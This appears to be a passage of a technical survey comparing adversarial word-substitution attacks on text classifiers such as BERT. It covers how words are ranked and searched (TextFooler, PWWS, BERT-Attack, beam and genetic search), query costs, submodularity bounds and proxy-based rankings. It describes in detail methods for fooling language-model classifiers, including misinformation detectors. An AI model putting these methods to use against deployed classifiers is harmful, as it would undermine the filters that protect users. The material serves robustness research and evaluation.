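*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word with the mask token and defines the word's importance as the resulting drop in the correct label's logit. A word can therefore score as important without affecting the prediction, since the predicted probabilities do not change if the other labels' logits fall by the same amount. The attack selects only the highest-ranked words, up to a fixed percentage of the text, and an ordinary BERT model proposes replacements for all of them in one pass. BERT reads the text unmasked because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", it might just as well suggest "dog".

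| Attack | How it scores a word | Queries before the first edit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Deletes it | n + 1 | Neighbours in word embeddings |
| DeepWordBug | Uses the unknown-word placeholder, or compares prefixes and suffixes | n + 1, or 2n for prefixes and suffixes | Misspellings |
| PWWS | Uses the placeholder, then multiplies by the best substitute's effect | n + 1, plus one per substitute | WordNet synonyms and names |
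| BERT-Attack | Uses the mask token | n + 1 | BERT's predictions |

BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% with 454 queries and a perturbation rate of 4.4%, better than TextFooler on all three measures. On SNLI hypotheses it used fewer queries than TextFooler (16 against 60) but left accuracy higher (7.4% against 4.0%). It needs fewer queries because it tests fewer replacements, so ranking makes up a larger share of the total. Ranking the words of an average IMDB review takes 216 queries, nearly half of the 454.

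Later researchers therefore looked for selection methods that need fewer queries, such as BinarySelect. An early attempt, *FASTWORDBUG* (Goodman, Lv and Wang, 2020), queries the target model with whole sentences and then picks words by their part of speech. On film reviews, it used 232 queries against a convolutional network, while DeepWordBug used 608.

### How much the order contributes

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing words in random order instead, at the same perturbation rate. With random order, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% on film-review sentences, 80.8% on AG's News and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 11.5%, 12.5% and 4.0% with the ranking. Because the perturbation rate was fixed, the random version could not make up for poor choices by changing more words, which favours the ranking.

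Li, Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on MultiNLI. BERT's accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack tried the most important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important words first. The attack changed 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0% of the words, respectively. Even the worst order fooled BERT on most texts, so on these short texts the ranking partly serves to reduce the number of edits.

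The comparison by Ren and colleagues is less favourable to ranking by deletion. They attacked six dataset-model pairs, none of them with a transformer, and always chose substitutes in the same way. Going through the words in order of saliency beat going from left to right in three cases, tied in one and did worse in two. For a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, accuracy fell to 9.64% in saliency order, with 14.38% of words replaced, and to 10.00% in reading order, with 15.06% replaced. The full PWWS score brought accuracy down to 5.50% with 3.81% of words replaced.

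This is probably because deletion measures how much the model relies on a word, while an attack also needs a substitute that changes the model's prediction. A word such as "excellent" may strongly affect the prediction, but all of its synonyms may have the same effect.

### What ranking once assumes

All these attacks rank the words only once, on the intact text. They assume that changing some words does not alter the influence of the others, or at least not their order. For deletions, the four-term interaction measures how much a word's influence does change. Word i scores f(X) − f(X without i) on the intact text and f(X without j) − f(X without both) once word j is gone. The first score minus the second is the interaction of i and j. In an additive model every interaction is zero, so the original ranking stays correct. With two classes, the model only needs to be additive in log odds, because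 converting log odds to probabilities preserves the order. Small interactions are also harmless if they do not reorder the words still to be changed.

Deleting words one at a time underrates words that play the same role, such as "superb" and "brilliant", because when one is deleted the other still supports the prediction. Both therefore start near the bottom of the list. After the attack replaces one with a weaker word, the other may become the most important word in the text, but its place in the list does not change. TextFooler eventually reaches it after extra edits and queries, but BERT-Attack may never do so, because it discards the lower part of the ranking.

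PWWS relies on the assumption twice, since it also chooses its substitutes on the intact text. TextFooler tests its substitutes on the current version.

In the "advertisement" example from Feng and colleagues, one deletion changed the ranking, which is direct evidence that scores shift. They call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that removing a word may hardly affect the prediction but still change how much the other words matter. They removed the least important words, whereas an attack starts with the most important ones, so the example does not establish how often an outdated ranking makes an attack fail.

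Updating the ranking requires more queries. Suppose a 20-word text has ten acceptable substitutes per word and the attack succeeds after three edits.

- Ranking once takes 21 queries, plus 30 to test substitutes, which makes 51.
- Deleting each unchanged word again after the first and second edits adds 19 and 18 queries, which makes 88.
- Greedy search, which tries every substitute of every unchanged word at each step and keeps the best, takes about 570.

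According to Yoo and colleagues, the number of queries grows linearly with the length of the text when the attack ranks the words once, and quadratically in greedy search. Their benchmark tests whether the extra queries raise the success rate enough to be worthwhile.

### Leave-one-out selection in 2026

Researchers still use these attacks and their way of selecting words. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial texts, uses TextFooler and PWWS among its four test attacks. The attack in *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by how much the correct label's probability drops when that token is deleted or masked, then changes only the three highest-scoring tokens.

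Its new part is the replacement step, in which a BERT model proposes 40 substitutes for each position. Reinforcement learning trains that model's output layer to lower the target model's confidence in the correct label. Training uses randomly chosen positions, so the attacker does not learn which words to select. The table shows the results on entailment, where the target model was a BERT classifier and the attack changed only the hypothesis.

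| Dataset | Accuracy, trained | Queries, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Queries, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03% | 13 | 5.73% | 18 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.90% | 15 | 3.00% | 14 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 0.80% | 16 | 2.10% | 32 |

The untrained version differs only in its replacement model, so the gains come from better substitutes. Chen and colleagues do not compare leave-one-out selection with other ways of choosing tokens, so its contribution to the result is unknown. The query counts also exclude training queries, which ran against the same kind of classifier.

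Selection probably accounts for most of the remaining queries. An average SNLI hypothesis has eight words, so scoring it takes at least nine of the 13 queries. Substitutes are also easier to find than in TextFooler because there is no grammar check. In one example, the attack changed the full stop after "people" to the letter "g", and the classifier's answer went from "entailment" to "neutral".

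## A controlled comparison of search algorithms

Attack papers often change both the search algorithm and the rules about substitutes, so an attack may beat its rivals because its search is better or only because its rules are looser. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an earlier genetic algorithm, but the two attacks filtered their altered texts differently. Another group reported that its sampling method beat the same genetic algorithm, but the group had dropped the checks that the new text kept its meaning. Yoo and colleagues separated the two factors by fixing the permitted substitutes and varying only the search.

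### The benchmark

The set of altered texts that an attack may produce is its search space. Yoo and colleagues used three:

| Source of substitutes | Similarity filters |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in word embeddings | Word embeddings and BERTScore |
| HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning | BERTScore |
| WordNet synonyms | Universal Sentence Encoder |

BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts from BERT's representations of their tokens. Each filter had a threshold of 0.9. Substitutes also had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and no attack could change a stop word or change any word twice. The target models were BERT and an LSTM, and the texts were 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 film-review sentences and 1,000 SNLI pairs. The goal of every search was to lower the probability of the correct label, with no limit on queries.

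### How each search works and what it costs

Let W be the number of words in the text, T the number of permitted substitutes per word, and k the number of words the attack changes.

**Word importance ranking** scores each word once, then goes through the words from highest score to lowest, testing T substitutes for each. For a text of W words, this takes W + kT queries, where k is the number of words it tries, so it never needs more than W + W·T. The benchmark includes versions that rank words by deleting them, by replacing them with the unknown-word placeholder (mask ranking), and by the PWWS score. A fourth version goes through the words in random order and needs no scoring queries.

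**Greedy search** tests every substitute for every unchanged word, keeps the best edit and repeats. For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the first round takes W·T queries, the second (W − 1)·T, and so on. If the attack changes every word, the total is T·W(W + 1)/2, which grows as W²·T. An attack that stops after k edits uses roughly k·W·T. The growth is still quadratic in practice, because longer texts usually need more edits.

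**Beam search** keeps the b best altered texts after each round, whereas greedy search keeps only one (b = 1). This multiplies the number of model queries by up to b, but a wider beam can find pairs of edits that work only together. Suppose a model classifies a review as "positive" with log odds of 3, three of the review's words have one substitute each, and the similarity filter allows two edits.

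| Words replaced | Drop in log odds |
|---|---|
| "charming" | 1.0 |
| "superb" | 0.8 |
| "brilliant" | 0.8 |
| "charming" and "superb" | 1.8 |
| "charming" and "brilliant" | 1.8 |
| "superb" and "brilliant" | 3.2 |

Greedy search replaces "charming" first, reaches a drop of 1.8 and fails to flip the label. A beam search of width 2 also keeps the text with either "superb" or "brilliant" replaced. In the next round it tests replacing both words, which flips the label.

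**The genetic algorithm** starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one randomly chosen word replaced by its best substitute. In each generation it keeps the best copy and builds the others by mixing the words of two parents, with better-scoring texts more likely to become parents. It then picks a random word in each new text and tests its substitutes. With p copies and g generations, the number of model queries grows with g·p·T and doesn't depend directly on the length of the text.

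**Particle swarm optimisation** also works on 60 texts. For each text, it scores every single substitution and draws one at random, favouring high scores. It then randomly swaps in words from the best version of that text so far and from the best text in the whole group. Scoring every substitution for every text takes g·p·W·T evaluations.

In the earlier example of a 20-word text with ten substitutes per word, three edits took 51 queries with ranking and about 570 with greedy search. The wider searches need more:

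| Search | Queries |
|---|---|
| Beam of width 8, three edits | up to 3,160 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 600 per generation |
| Particle swarm | up to 12,000 per round |

### Results on long reviews

On Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes, a wider search against BERT bought a few points of success at a steep price.

| Search | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 |
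| Mask ranking | 33.2% | 187 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks, so each row covers a different set of reviews. The stronger searches also succeeded on harder reviews, which raised their averages. The genetic algorithm did worse than greedy search here, with 37.6% success and 5,098 queries. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, it beat the wide beam in only one and used more queries in 11.

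The random-order version is the control for word ranking. Mask ranking raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points over random order but tripled the number of queries to 187, about two thirds of which were used to score words. On film-review sentences with the same kind of substitutes, the two had nearly the same success rate (17.8% for mask ranking, 17.6% for random order). Random order did far worse in Jin and colleagues' test, which held the perturbation rate fixed.

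In this benchmark the random version could change more words, and it did. On reviews that every search broke, the perturbation rate (the share of words changed) was 8.18% for random order, 6.48% for mask ranking and 3.41% for greedy search, or about twelve, ten and five words in a 150-word review. The particle swarm had the highest success rate but changed 6.61% of the words, almost twice as many as greedy search. Texts with fewer changed words generally stayed closer to the original in meaning.

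Ranking sometimes takes more queries than greedy search. On SNLI with embedding substitutes, mask ranking took 22 queries, while greedy search took 7 and had a slightly higher success rate (19.8% against 19.3%). The thresholds leave so few substitutes that trying all of them takes fewer queries than scoring every word. With larger search spaces and longer texts, the quadratic term in greedy search's query count dominates. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for texts longer than a few sentences.

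### Interactions or a poor guide?

On film-review sentences with HowNet substitutes, 53.6% of attacks on BERT succeeded when they ranked words by deletion, compared with 78.6% when they used greedy search. The gap may arise because words interact, so that a ranking made on the intact text is wrong after the first edit, or because the effect of deleting a word is a poor guide to the effect of replacing it.

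Suppose a two-class model is additive in log odds and the rules on substitutes apply to each word separately. The best substitute for a word is then the same whatever happens to the other words. An attack that goes through the whole text and keeps every helpful substitute therefore ends with the same text in any order, so every order succeeds on the same reviews. A bad order wastes edits and queries, but it can cause a failure only if something limits the number of edits.

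Success rates can therefore differ only if the words interact or a constraint applies to them jointly. The benchmark has such a constraint, because BERTScore compares the whole altered text with the original. Each edit uses up some of the permitted difference, so an attack that makes too many weak edits has no room left for strong ones. If deletion is a poor guide to which words to edit, an attack that relies on it can fail even when the words do not interact.

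The PWWS ranking helps to tell the two apart. It measures the effect of replacement directly by testing every substitute on the intact text, but it doesn't update its order after an edit. Greedy search also measures the effect directly, and it updates its order after each edit. The table shows success rates against BERT.

| Texts and substitutes | Random order | Deletion | PWWS | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
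| Film reviews, HowNet | 48.8% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| Film reviews, WordNet | 53.4% | 54.0% | 58.2% | 59.4% |
| Film reviews, embeddings | 17.6% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 72.3% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 53.9% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| Yelp, embeddings | 29.9% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% |

With HowNet substitutes on film reviews, PWWS closes 20 of the 25 points between deletion and greedy search. On a first reading, about four fifths of the gap arises because deletion is a poor guide, and at most one fifth because the order is outdated. The gap is smaller on the LSTM but splits in nearly the same way, with deletion at 80.2%, PWWS at 86.2% and greedy search at 87.6%.

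This is consistent with the small number of edits. On the film-review sentences that every search attacked successfully, greedy search changed 6.14% of the words, or between one and two words in a 20-word sentence. If a single substitution is enough, greedy search finds it in its first round, PWWS probably ranks it near the top, and interactions between edits cannot matter.

The split looks different on long reviews, which need more edits. On Yelp, PWWS closes only 1.6 of the 5.8 points with embedding substitutes, and 3.9 of 8.9 with WordNet. Updating the order seems to matter more when the attack has to change several words, as expected if the words interact.

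Several things confound these estimates. PWWS multiplies the effect of the best substitute by a weight based on masking the word, so it doesn't measure the effect of replacement alone. Deletion ranking also makes more edits before it succeeds, which gives interactions more chances to make its order wrong, so they may account for part of the 20 points. The film-review rates come from 500 sentences, so chance alone could move each by about two points. PWWS beats greedy search in two rows, so updating the order does not always help. Ranking by deletion again after every edit would isolate the effect of updating, but the benchmark doesn't include that method.

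### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Greedy search can miss the best set of edits, but there is a limit to how much it loses when edits have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest score that an attack can reach for the wrong label by replacing only words at the positions in S. The function is submodular if adding a position i helps at least as much before other edits as after them:

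f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(R ∪ {i}) − f(R), for every R that contains S but not i

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give an equivalent condition for pairs of positions:

f(S ∪ {i}) + f(S ∪ {j}) ≥ f(S ∪ {i, j}) + f(S)

Moving every term to one side gives the four-term interaction of the two edits, which must be zero or negative no matter which edits came before. It is exactly zero for an additive model. The example with "superb" and "brilliant" violates the condition, since 0.8 + 0.8 is less than 3.2 + 0.

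To derive the guarantee, suppose the attack may change m words, and let G be the gain from the best set of m words.

1. At any point, adding the whole best set to the current edits would close the remaining shortfall.
2. Because returns diminish, at least one word in that set closes 1/m of the shortfall or more on its own.
3. Greedy search picks the most helpful word available, so each step shrinks the shortfall to at most (1 − 1/m) of its previous size.
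4. After m steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/m)^m · G, which is less than G/e.

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible gain, or about 63%. That may not be enough to flip the label. If the model favours the original label by log odds of 3 and the best edits gain 4, greedy search is guaranteed to gain only about 2.5. Attackers' greedy search also fixes each substitute once chosen, whereas f(S) assumes the best combination of substitutes at all positions in S.

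Lei and colleagues show that finding the best edits is NP-hard for classifiers in general, and prove that f is submodular for two kinds of network under narrow conditions.

The first is a simplified convolutional network, which slides filters over windows of words and keeps each filter's highest value. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, the network has no dropout or softmax, and the attack may use only substitutes that do not lower any filter's response. Returns diminish because a new edit raises a filter's output only if it produces a value above the highest so far, and earlier edits can only raise that highest value.

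The second is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh are not concave over their full range, because ReLU's slope increases at zero and tanh is concave only for positive inputs.

Lei and colleagues tested a convolutional network with dropout and an LSTM with 512 hidden units, neither of which their theorems cover. They attacked the convolutional network with ordinary greedy search and with a method that picks five words by gradient and tests combinations of replacements together. When up to 20% of the words could be changed, the joint method succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, against 28.4% for greedy search, and on 55.9% of Yelp reviews, against 45.0%. Interactions between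 words would explain this gain, but Lei and colleagues also suggest that dropout adds noise to each output, which can hide the effect of a single word.

Neither theorem covers transformers. Yoo and colleagues suggest in their ideas for future work that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, but they do not test this. Greedy search comes close to the wide beam in their results, but that is weak evidence of submodularity. Greedy search also finds the best edits in any model that is additive in log odds, and such a model is not submodular on the probability scale. In the earlier example of two positive words that each add 3 to the log odds, replacing the first with a neutral word raises the probability of the wrong label by about 0.045, and replacing the second raises it by ten times as much.

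The particle swarm also succeeded on at least 7.7% of the Yelp reviews where greedy search had failed. Those failures are consistent with submodularity, because the guarantee still allows greedy search to miss more than a third of the possible gain.

### Later comparisons

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) added simpler baselines to the same framework. They had adapted a method from image attacks that estimates gradients from queries, but it barely improved on the existing searches. On film reviews with embedding substitutes, a baseline that picked random words and random permitted substitutes changed BERT's prediction on 11.5% of sentences with about five queries. Letting the baseline return to words and keep sampling raised this to 17.3% with 15 queries, about the same as deletion ranking (17.0% with 30). Greedy search reached 20.6%.

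They traced this to the very small search space. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, the average entry in the embedding vocabulary has 0.72 neighbours, and the other filters remove some of those.

They then removed all the filters and gave each search the 50 nearest neighbours of every word. The table shows the results on film reviews.

| Search | Attack success rate | Queries | Perturbation rate |
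|---|---|---|---|
| Random, repeated sampling | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Random order, best substitute | 99.6% | 173 | 20.2% |
| Deletion ranking | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| PWWS ranking | 99.6% | 894 | 10.0% |
| Greedy | 100.0% | 1,112 | 9.2% |

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for useful research on search methods. The success rates support this, but the perturbation rates are more informative, because a sentence with more than a third of its words replaced has probably lost its meaning. Without a filter on the whole text, the order of the edits hardly affects whether an attack succeeds, though with success this close to 100%, the test could not have revealed much of a difference. A better order instead reduces the number of edits. Here too, PWWS closes most of the gap between deletion ranking and greedy search, 6.4 of 7.2 points.

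Belde and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 on IMDB reviews. They took all substitutes from WordNet, varied only the method of selecting words, and did not limit the number of edits. Every method succeeded against Llama 3 on 97% to 100% of the reviews, but the average number of queries ranged from 415 to 581.

Newer attacks still tend to change the search and the search space together. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a genetic algorithm that picks words at random and takes substitutes from embeddings of the surrounding words. On film reviews, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from a BERT model, lowered it to 36.5%. But the genetic algorithm also changed more of the words (20.7% against BAE's 13.7%), used twice as many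 queries and had no part-of-speech or similarity filter, so its better result may not come from the genetic search.

Loose filters on the altered texts can make a strong search look better than it is. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, used beam search with substitutes from a language model and allowed it to delete words. On a fact-checking task, the attack flipped practically every prediction. Human judges rated a sample from that task, mostly attacks on a classifier already trained to resist adversarial texts, and found that 7% of the altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues also found that ranking words with LIME instead of masking them one at a time improved the results on two tasks when the target was a transformer, but took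 many more queries.

Attackers still choose a search algorithm partly by how many queries a wide search would need. *PivotAttack* (2026), a label-only attack, uses greedy search because another part of its method takes up most of the query budget. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) instead combine existing label-only attacks, since each one succeeds on a partly different set of texts. They run three attacks in a fixed order, and each starts again from the original text with whatever queries remain. They chose this sequence from the 210 possible ordered selections of three attacks out of seven, searching once on a small set of film reviews. They report that it beats the strongest single attacks on other datasets and models.

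Word substitution is much less effective against some current models than it was against BERT. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a language model that answers questions with a probability or a choice among options instead of text. They discarded altered inputs that changed the correct answer. Synonym replacement, paraphrasing and reordering the options each flipped at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. Search still made a large difference across their twelve kinds of attack, many of which add text instead of replacing words. On a sample of 465 question-attack pairs, a single proposed edit flipped 13.1% of the decisions, while an adaptive search that used Jev's answers to guide further proposals flipped 43.2%.

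## Predicting important words without querying the target model

Ranking the words of an average IMDB review by deletion takes 216 queries to the target model before the attack changes any words. An attacker can avoid these queries by taking the ranking from a proxy, which is a separate model or a table of word scores prepared in advance. This ranking describes the proxy, so it is evidence about the target model only if both rely on the same words.

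### Attention scores and hashed substitutes

*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) scores each word by multiplying an attention score by a substitution score. The attention score comes from a proxy model and uses no queries to the target model. The substitution score measures how far the word's synonyms can lower the probability of the original label, and it uses fewer queries than testing every synonym would. Neither score involves deleting a word, so the method avoids the unnatural texts that deletions can produce.

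The proxy is an attention model, a network that gives each word a weight and classifies the text from the weighted words. It computes all the weights in one pass. A black-box attacker cannot see the target model's training data, so Maheshwary and colleagues trained the proxy on other data. They used Yelp reviews for attacks on IMDB classifiers, IMDB reviews for attacks on Yelp classifiers, and SNLI for attacks on MultiNLI classifiers. The proxies were older types of network, while the targets were BERT and an LSTM.

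The substitution score takes four steps for each word:

1. Put each permitted synonym into the text and turn each altered text into a vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder.
2. Draw five random directions and record on which side of each one the vector lies. This gives a code of five bits, and texts with the same code go into the same bucket.
3. Repeat step 2 with 15 different sets of directions and keep the set that produces the fewest buckets.
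4. Query the target model with one randomly chosen text per bucket. The largest drop in the original label's probability is the word's substitution score.

This technique is called locality-sensitive hashing, and it works because similar vectors tend to get the same code. Two vectors at an angle θ lie on the same side of a random direction with probability 1 − θ/180°. At an angle of 10°, all five bits match with probability (1 − 10/180)⁵, or about 0.75. The paper cites a bound on the chance that two such vectors get different codes in all 15 rounds, which at this angle is about one in a billion. But the attack keeps only one round, so it will separate some near-duplicates and use extra queries on them.

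The review "a warm and funny film" from the TextFooler example shows how the scores combine. Suppose the proxy gives the weights in the table and the attack skips "a" and "and" because they are stop words.

| Word | Attention weight | Buckets of substitutes | Queried | Largest drop | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.45 | amusing, humorous / comical, hilarious | humorous, comical | 0.17 | 0.077 |
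| warm | 0.25 | lukewarm, tepid / heated | lukewarm, heated | 0.28 | 0.070 |
| film | 0.20 | movie, picture | movie | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The ranking takes six queries, including one for the original text, whereas testing all nine substitutes would take ten. The substitution scores alone would put "warm" first, but the attention weights move "funny" ahead of it. The ranking also depends on which substitutes the attack happens to draw. If it had drawn "hilarious" instead of "comical", the largest drop for "funny" would have been 0.05 and "warm" would have come first.

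After ranking the words, the attack replaces them in that order and tests every permitted substitute, without hashing, until the label changes. The ranking still needs at least one query for each word that has a substitute, so the number of queries grows with the length of the text.

### Queries saved and what the ranking contributes

Maheshwary and colleagues compared their attack with four others, each time using the other attack's rules for substitute words so that only the search differed. The table shows the results for BERT on IMDB.

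| Rival attack | Queries, rival | Queries, new attack | Success, rival | Success, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,351 | 737 | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 7,945 | 379 | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 1,584 | 563 | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| TextFooler | 1,130 | 750 | 98.8% | 98.4% |

They report that the attack uses 75% fewer queries on average and lowers the success rate by less than two points. Much of that average comes from large reductions relative to the two population-based searches. Compared with TextFooler, the attack used 34% fewer queries on IMDB and only 12% fewer on the short MultiNLI texts (100 instead of 113). It also changed more words than PWWS, 7.5% of each IMDB review compared with 5.2%.

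A separate test on BERT with the PWWS substitutes removed one or both parts of the ranking. These are the IMDB results:

| Ranking | Attack success rate | Perturbation rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

The random-order control used the fewest queries here and on Yelp and MultiNLI. Compared with random order, the full ranking raised the success rate by six points and nearly halved the number of edits.

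Ranking words by attention alone uses no queries and led to fewer edits than random order, yet the attack used 343 more queries. Harder reviews cannot plausibly explain the gap, because if the other reviews took the same number of queries in both versions, the extra 3.5% of successes would have needed nearly 10,000 queries each. The version without hashing may have queried substitutes during the ranking, in which case its count does not measure how many queries an attack needs with an attention ranking.

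### A word selector trained on another domain

*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le et al., 2020) ranks words without querying the target model. It trains two networks together on a dataset similar to the target model's. A selector picks k words from each text, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. Training pushes the selector towards the words most informative about the label. The attacker then discards the classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words of new texts. The rest of the attack follows TextFooler.

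With a selector trained on Yelp reviews, the attack used 874 queries per IMDB review against BERT, while TextFooler used 981. The two attacks left BERT with about the same accuracy (11.3% and 11.9%). On film-review sentences, the attack used slightly more queries than TextFooler (184 and 182).

The attack saved fewer queries than the deletion ranking uses. Skipping the deletions should save about 216 queries on an average IMDB review, but the attack saved only 107, so it must have used about 109 more on replacements. It also changed more words than TextFooler in all eight combinations of model and dataset, for example 22 instead of 18.7 per IMDB review with BERT. Both differences suggest that the selector's ranking fitted the target model less well than the deletion ranking did. The results may also overstate how well the method works, because Hossam and colleagues report results for the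 training dataset that worked best for each target, which an attacker would have to find by trial.

A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2021), trained the selector to reproduce the target model's probabilities. Queries per attack fell in three of four cases, for example from 403 to 346 for a convolutional network on IMDB, but rose from 440 to 653 for an LSTM on the same dataset. Hossam and colleagues argue that a more accurate ranking leads to fewer edits and therefore fewer queries. By that argument, training on the LSTM's outputs made the ranking less accurate.

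In another version, the selector learned from the target model's outputs on 5,000 test reviews, and the per-attack counts leave out those queries. This version saved about 20 queries per attack on the convolutional network, so an attacker would have to attack about 250 reviews to make up for the queries used in training.

### Scores collected from earlier attacks

A proxy can also be a table of substitutions that worked before. *BufferSearch*, by Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), ranks words by deletion but records how much each substitute lowered the target model's confidence in earlier attacks. It then skips substitutes that a statistical test does not show to be stronger than a benchmark substitute. On IMDB, it used 502 queries against BERT, compared with 694 for TextFooler, and BERT's accuracy was almost the same after either attack.

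Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, build the whole table beforehand. They run PWWS on about 10,000 training texts and compute a score, called Adversarial Boosting Preference, for replacing a word w with w′:

A(w, w′) = (times w′ replaced w / times w occurred) × (average drop in the correct label's output)

If "funny" occurs in 50 positive reviews, "comical" replaces it in 10 of them, and the average drop is 0.30, the score is (10/50) × 0.30 = 0.06. Each class has its own table because the useful substitutions differ between positive and negative texts.

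One attack uses the table without any queries and replaces the highest-ranked 25% of words with their best-scoring substitutes. A second attack replaces words one at a time and queries the target model after each. If the label never changes, it tries random substitutions that favour high scores. Finally, it restores words that did not need replacing. Against BERT on IMDB, this guided attack used 28 queries and succeeded on 99.9% of reviews, while PWWS used 4,681 and succeeded on all of them. On film-review sentences, it used 25 queries while PWWS used 398, with nearly the same success rate (89.3% versus 88.9%).

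The figure of 28 queries excludes those used to build the table. Running PWWS on 10,000 IMDB reviews at 4,681 queries each takes about 47 million queries, so the table reduces the total number of queries only after roughly 10,000 further attacks. In the main experiments, the attacks used to build the table ran on the same model that Yu and colleagues later attacked.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a similar dictionary for sentiment classifiers. They took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB, leaving out stop words and names, and attacked 100 reviews containing each word with a modified TextFooler until each review had yielded 100 successful attacks. Each recorded substitution then received a combined score:

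score = drop in confidence + LIME score + frequency of success − loss of similarity

The score rises when later attacks succeed and falls when they fail. Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries. The attack applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes or it has tried 30, then undoes the unnecessary ones.

| Attack on BERT, IMDB | Attack success rate | Queries |
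|---|---|---|
| Dictionary from the target model | 99.70% | 27.5 |
| Dictionary from a similar model | 99.29% | 30.0 |
| Explain2Attack | 99.36% | 39.3 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 106.7 |
| PWWS | 97.39% | 1,438.8 |

Both dictionary results come after 2,000 practice attacks on the target model, and the query counts exclude those attacks. Without the practice attacks, the dictionary from the target model needed 29.1 queries and succeeded on 98.51% of reviews.

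The query counts in this table are not comparable with those in other papers. Explain2Attack used 874 queries against BERT in its own paper, and TextFooler's 107 queries in this table are fewer than the 216 needed just to rank the words in an average IMDB review. Enhos and colleagues probably used shorter texts or a different version of these attacks.

Both tables rely on the assumption that a substitution has much the same effect in every text of a class. In a negative review, "good" gets the same score whether it follows "not" or appears in a passage of faint praise. The tables therefore cannot represent interactions between words, and the queries during the attack have to correct for this.

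### Evidence that proxy and target agree

A deletion score measures the target model directly, whereas a proxy's score only predicts the target's behavior and can be wrong even when the proxy classifies texts equally well. Two sentiment classifiers with the same accuracy might rely on different words, one on "superb" and the other on "brilliant". Lv and colleagues warn that learned rankings such as Explain2Attack's may be sensitive to the choice of dataset and training quality.

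Attack success is weak evidence that the proxy and the target model agree on which words matter, because the attack tests replacements on the target model, which corrects for the proxy's mistakes. Maheshwary and colleagues found that even attacking words in random order succeeded on 90.5% of IMDB reviews. The number of edits is more informative, since a poor ranking leads to unnecessary edits.

The dictionary experiments show that attack success can be a misleading sign of how well one model's dictionary fits another model. Enhos and colleagues used the dictionary built on BERT to attack a convolutional and a recurrent network and succeeded on more than 96% of reviews. They also used dictionaries for defence, by reversing the highest-scoring substitutions found in a text before classifying it. Under this defence, the convolutional network's accuracy on unattacked reviews was only 62.3% with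 BERT's dictionary, compared with 90.5% with its own. They attribute the gap to differences between the models' highest-scoring substitutions.

The attack without queries is a cleaner test because nothing corrects the table. On film-review sentences, it succeeded against BERT 68.3% of the time with BERT's own scores, 48.2% with scores from ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and 44.7% with scores from an LSTM. So some of the information in the scores is specific to the model. Yu and colleagues did not try replacing a random 25% of the words, which might also flip many labels, so it is unclear how much of the information is shared.

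*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) compares the words that several classifiers rely on by replacing each word of a text with the unknown-word placeholder and measuring the effect. In the example shown, most classifiers relied mainly on the same three words, "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while models that read single characters showed a clearly different pattern. One text is not enough to establish how often classifiers agree like this.

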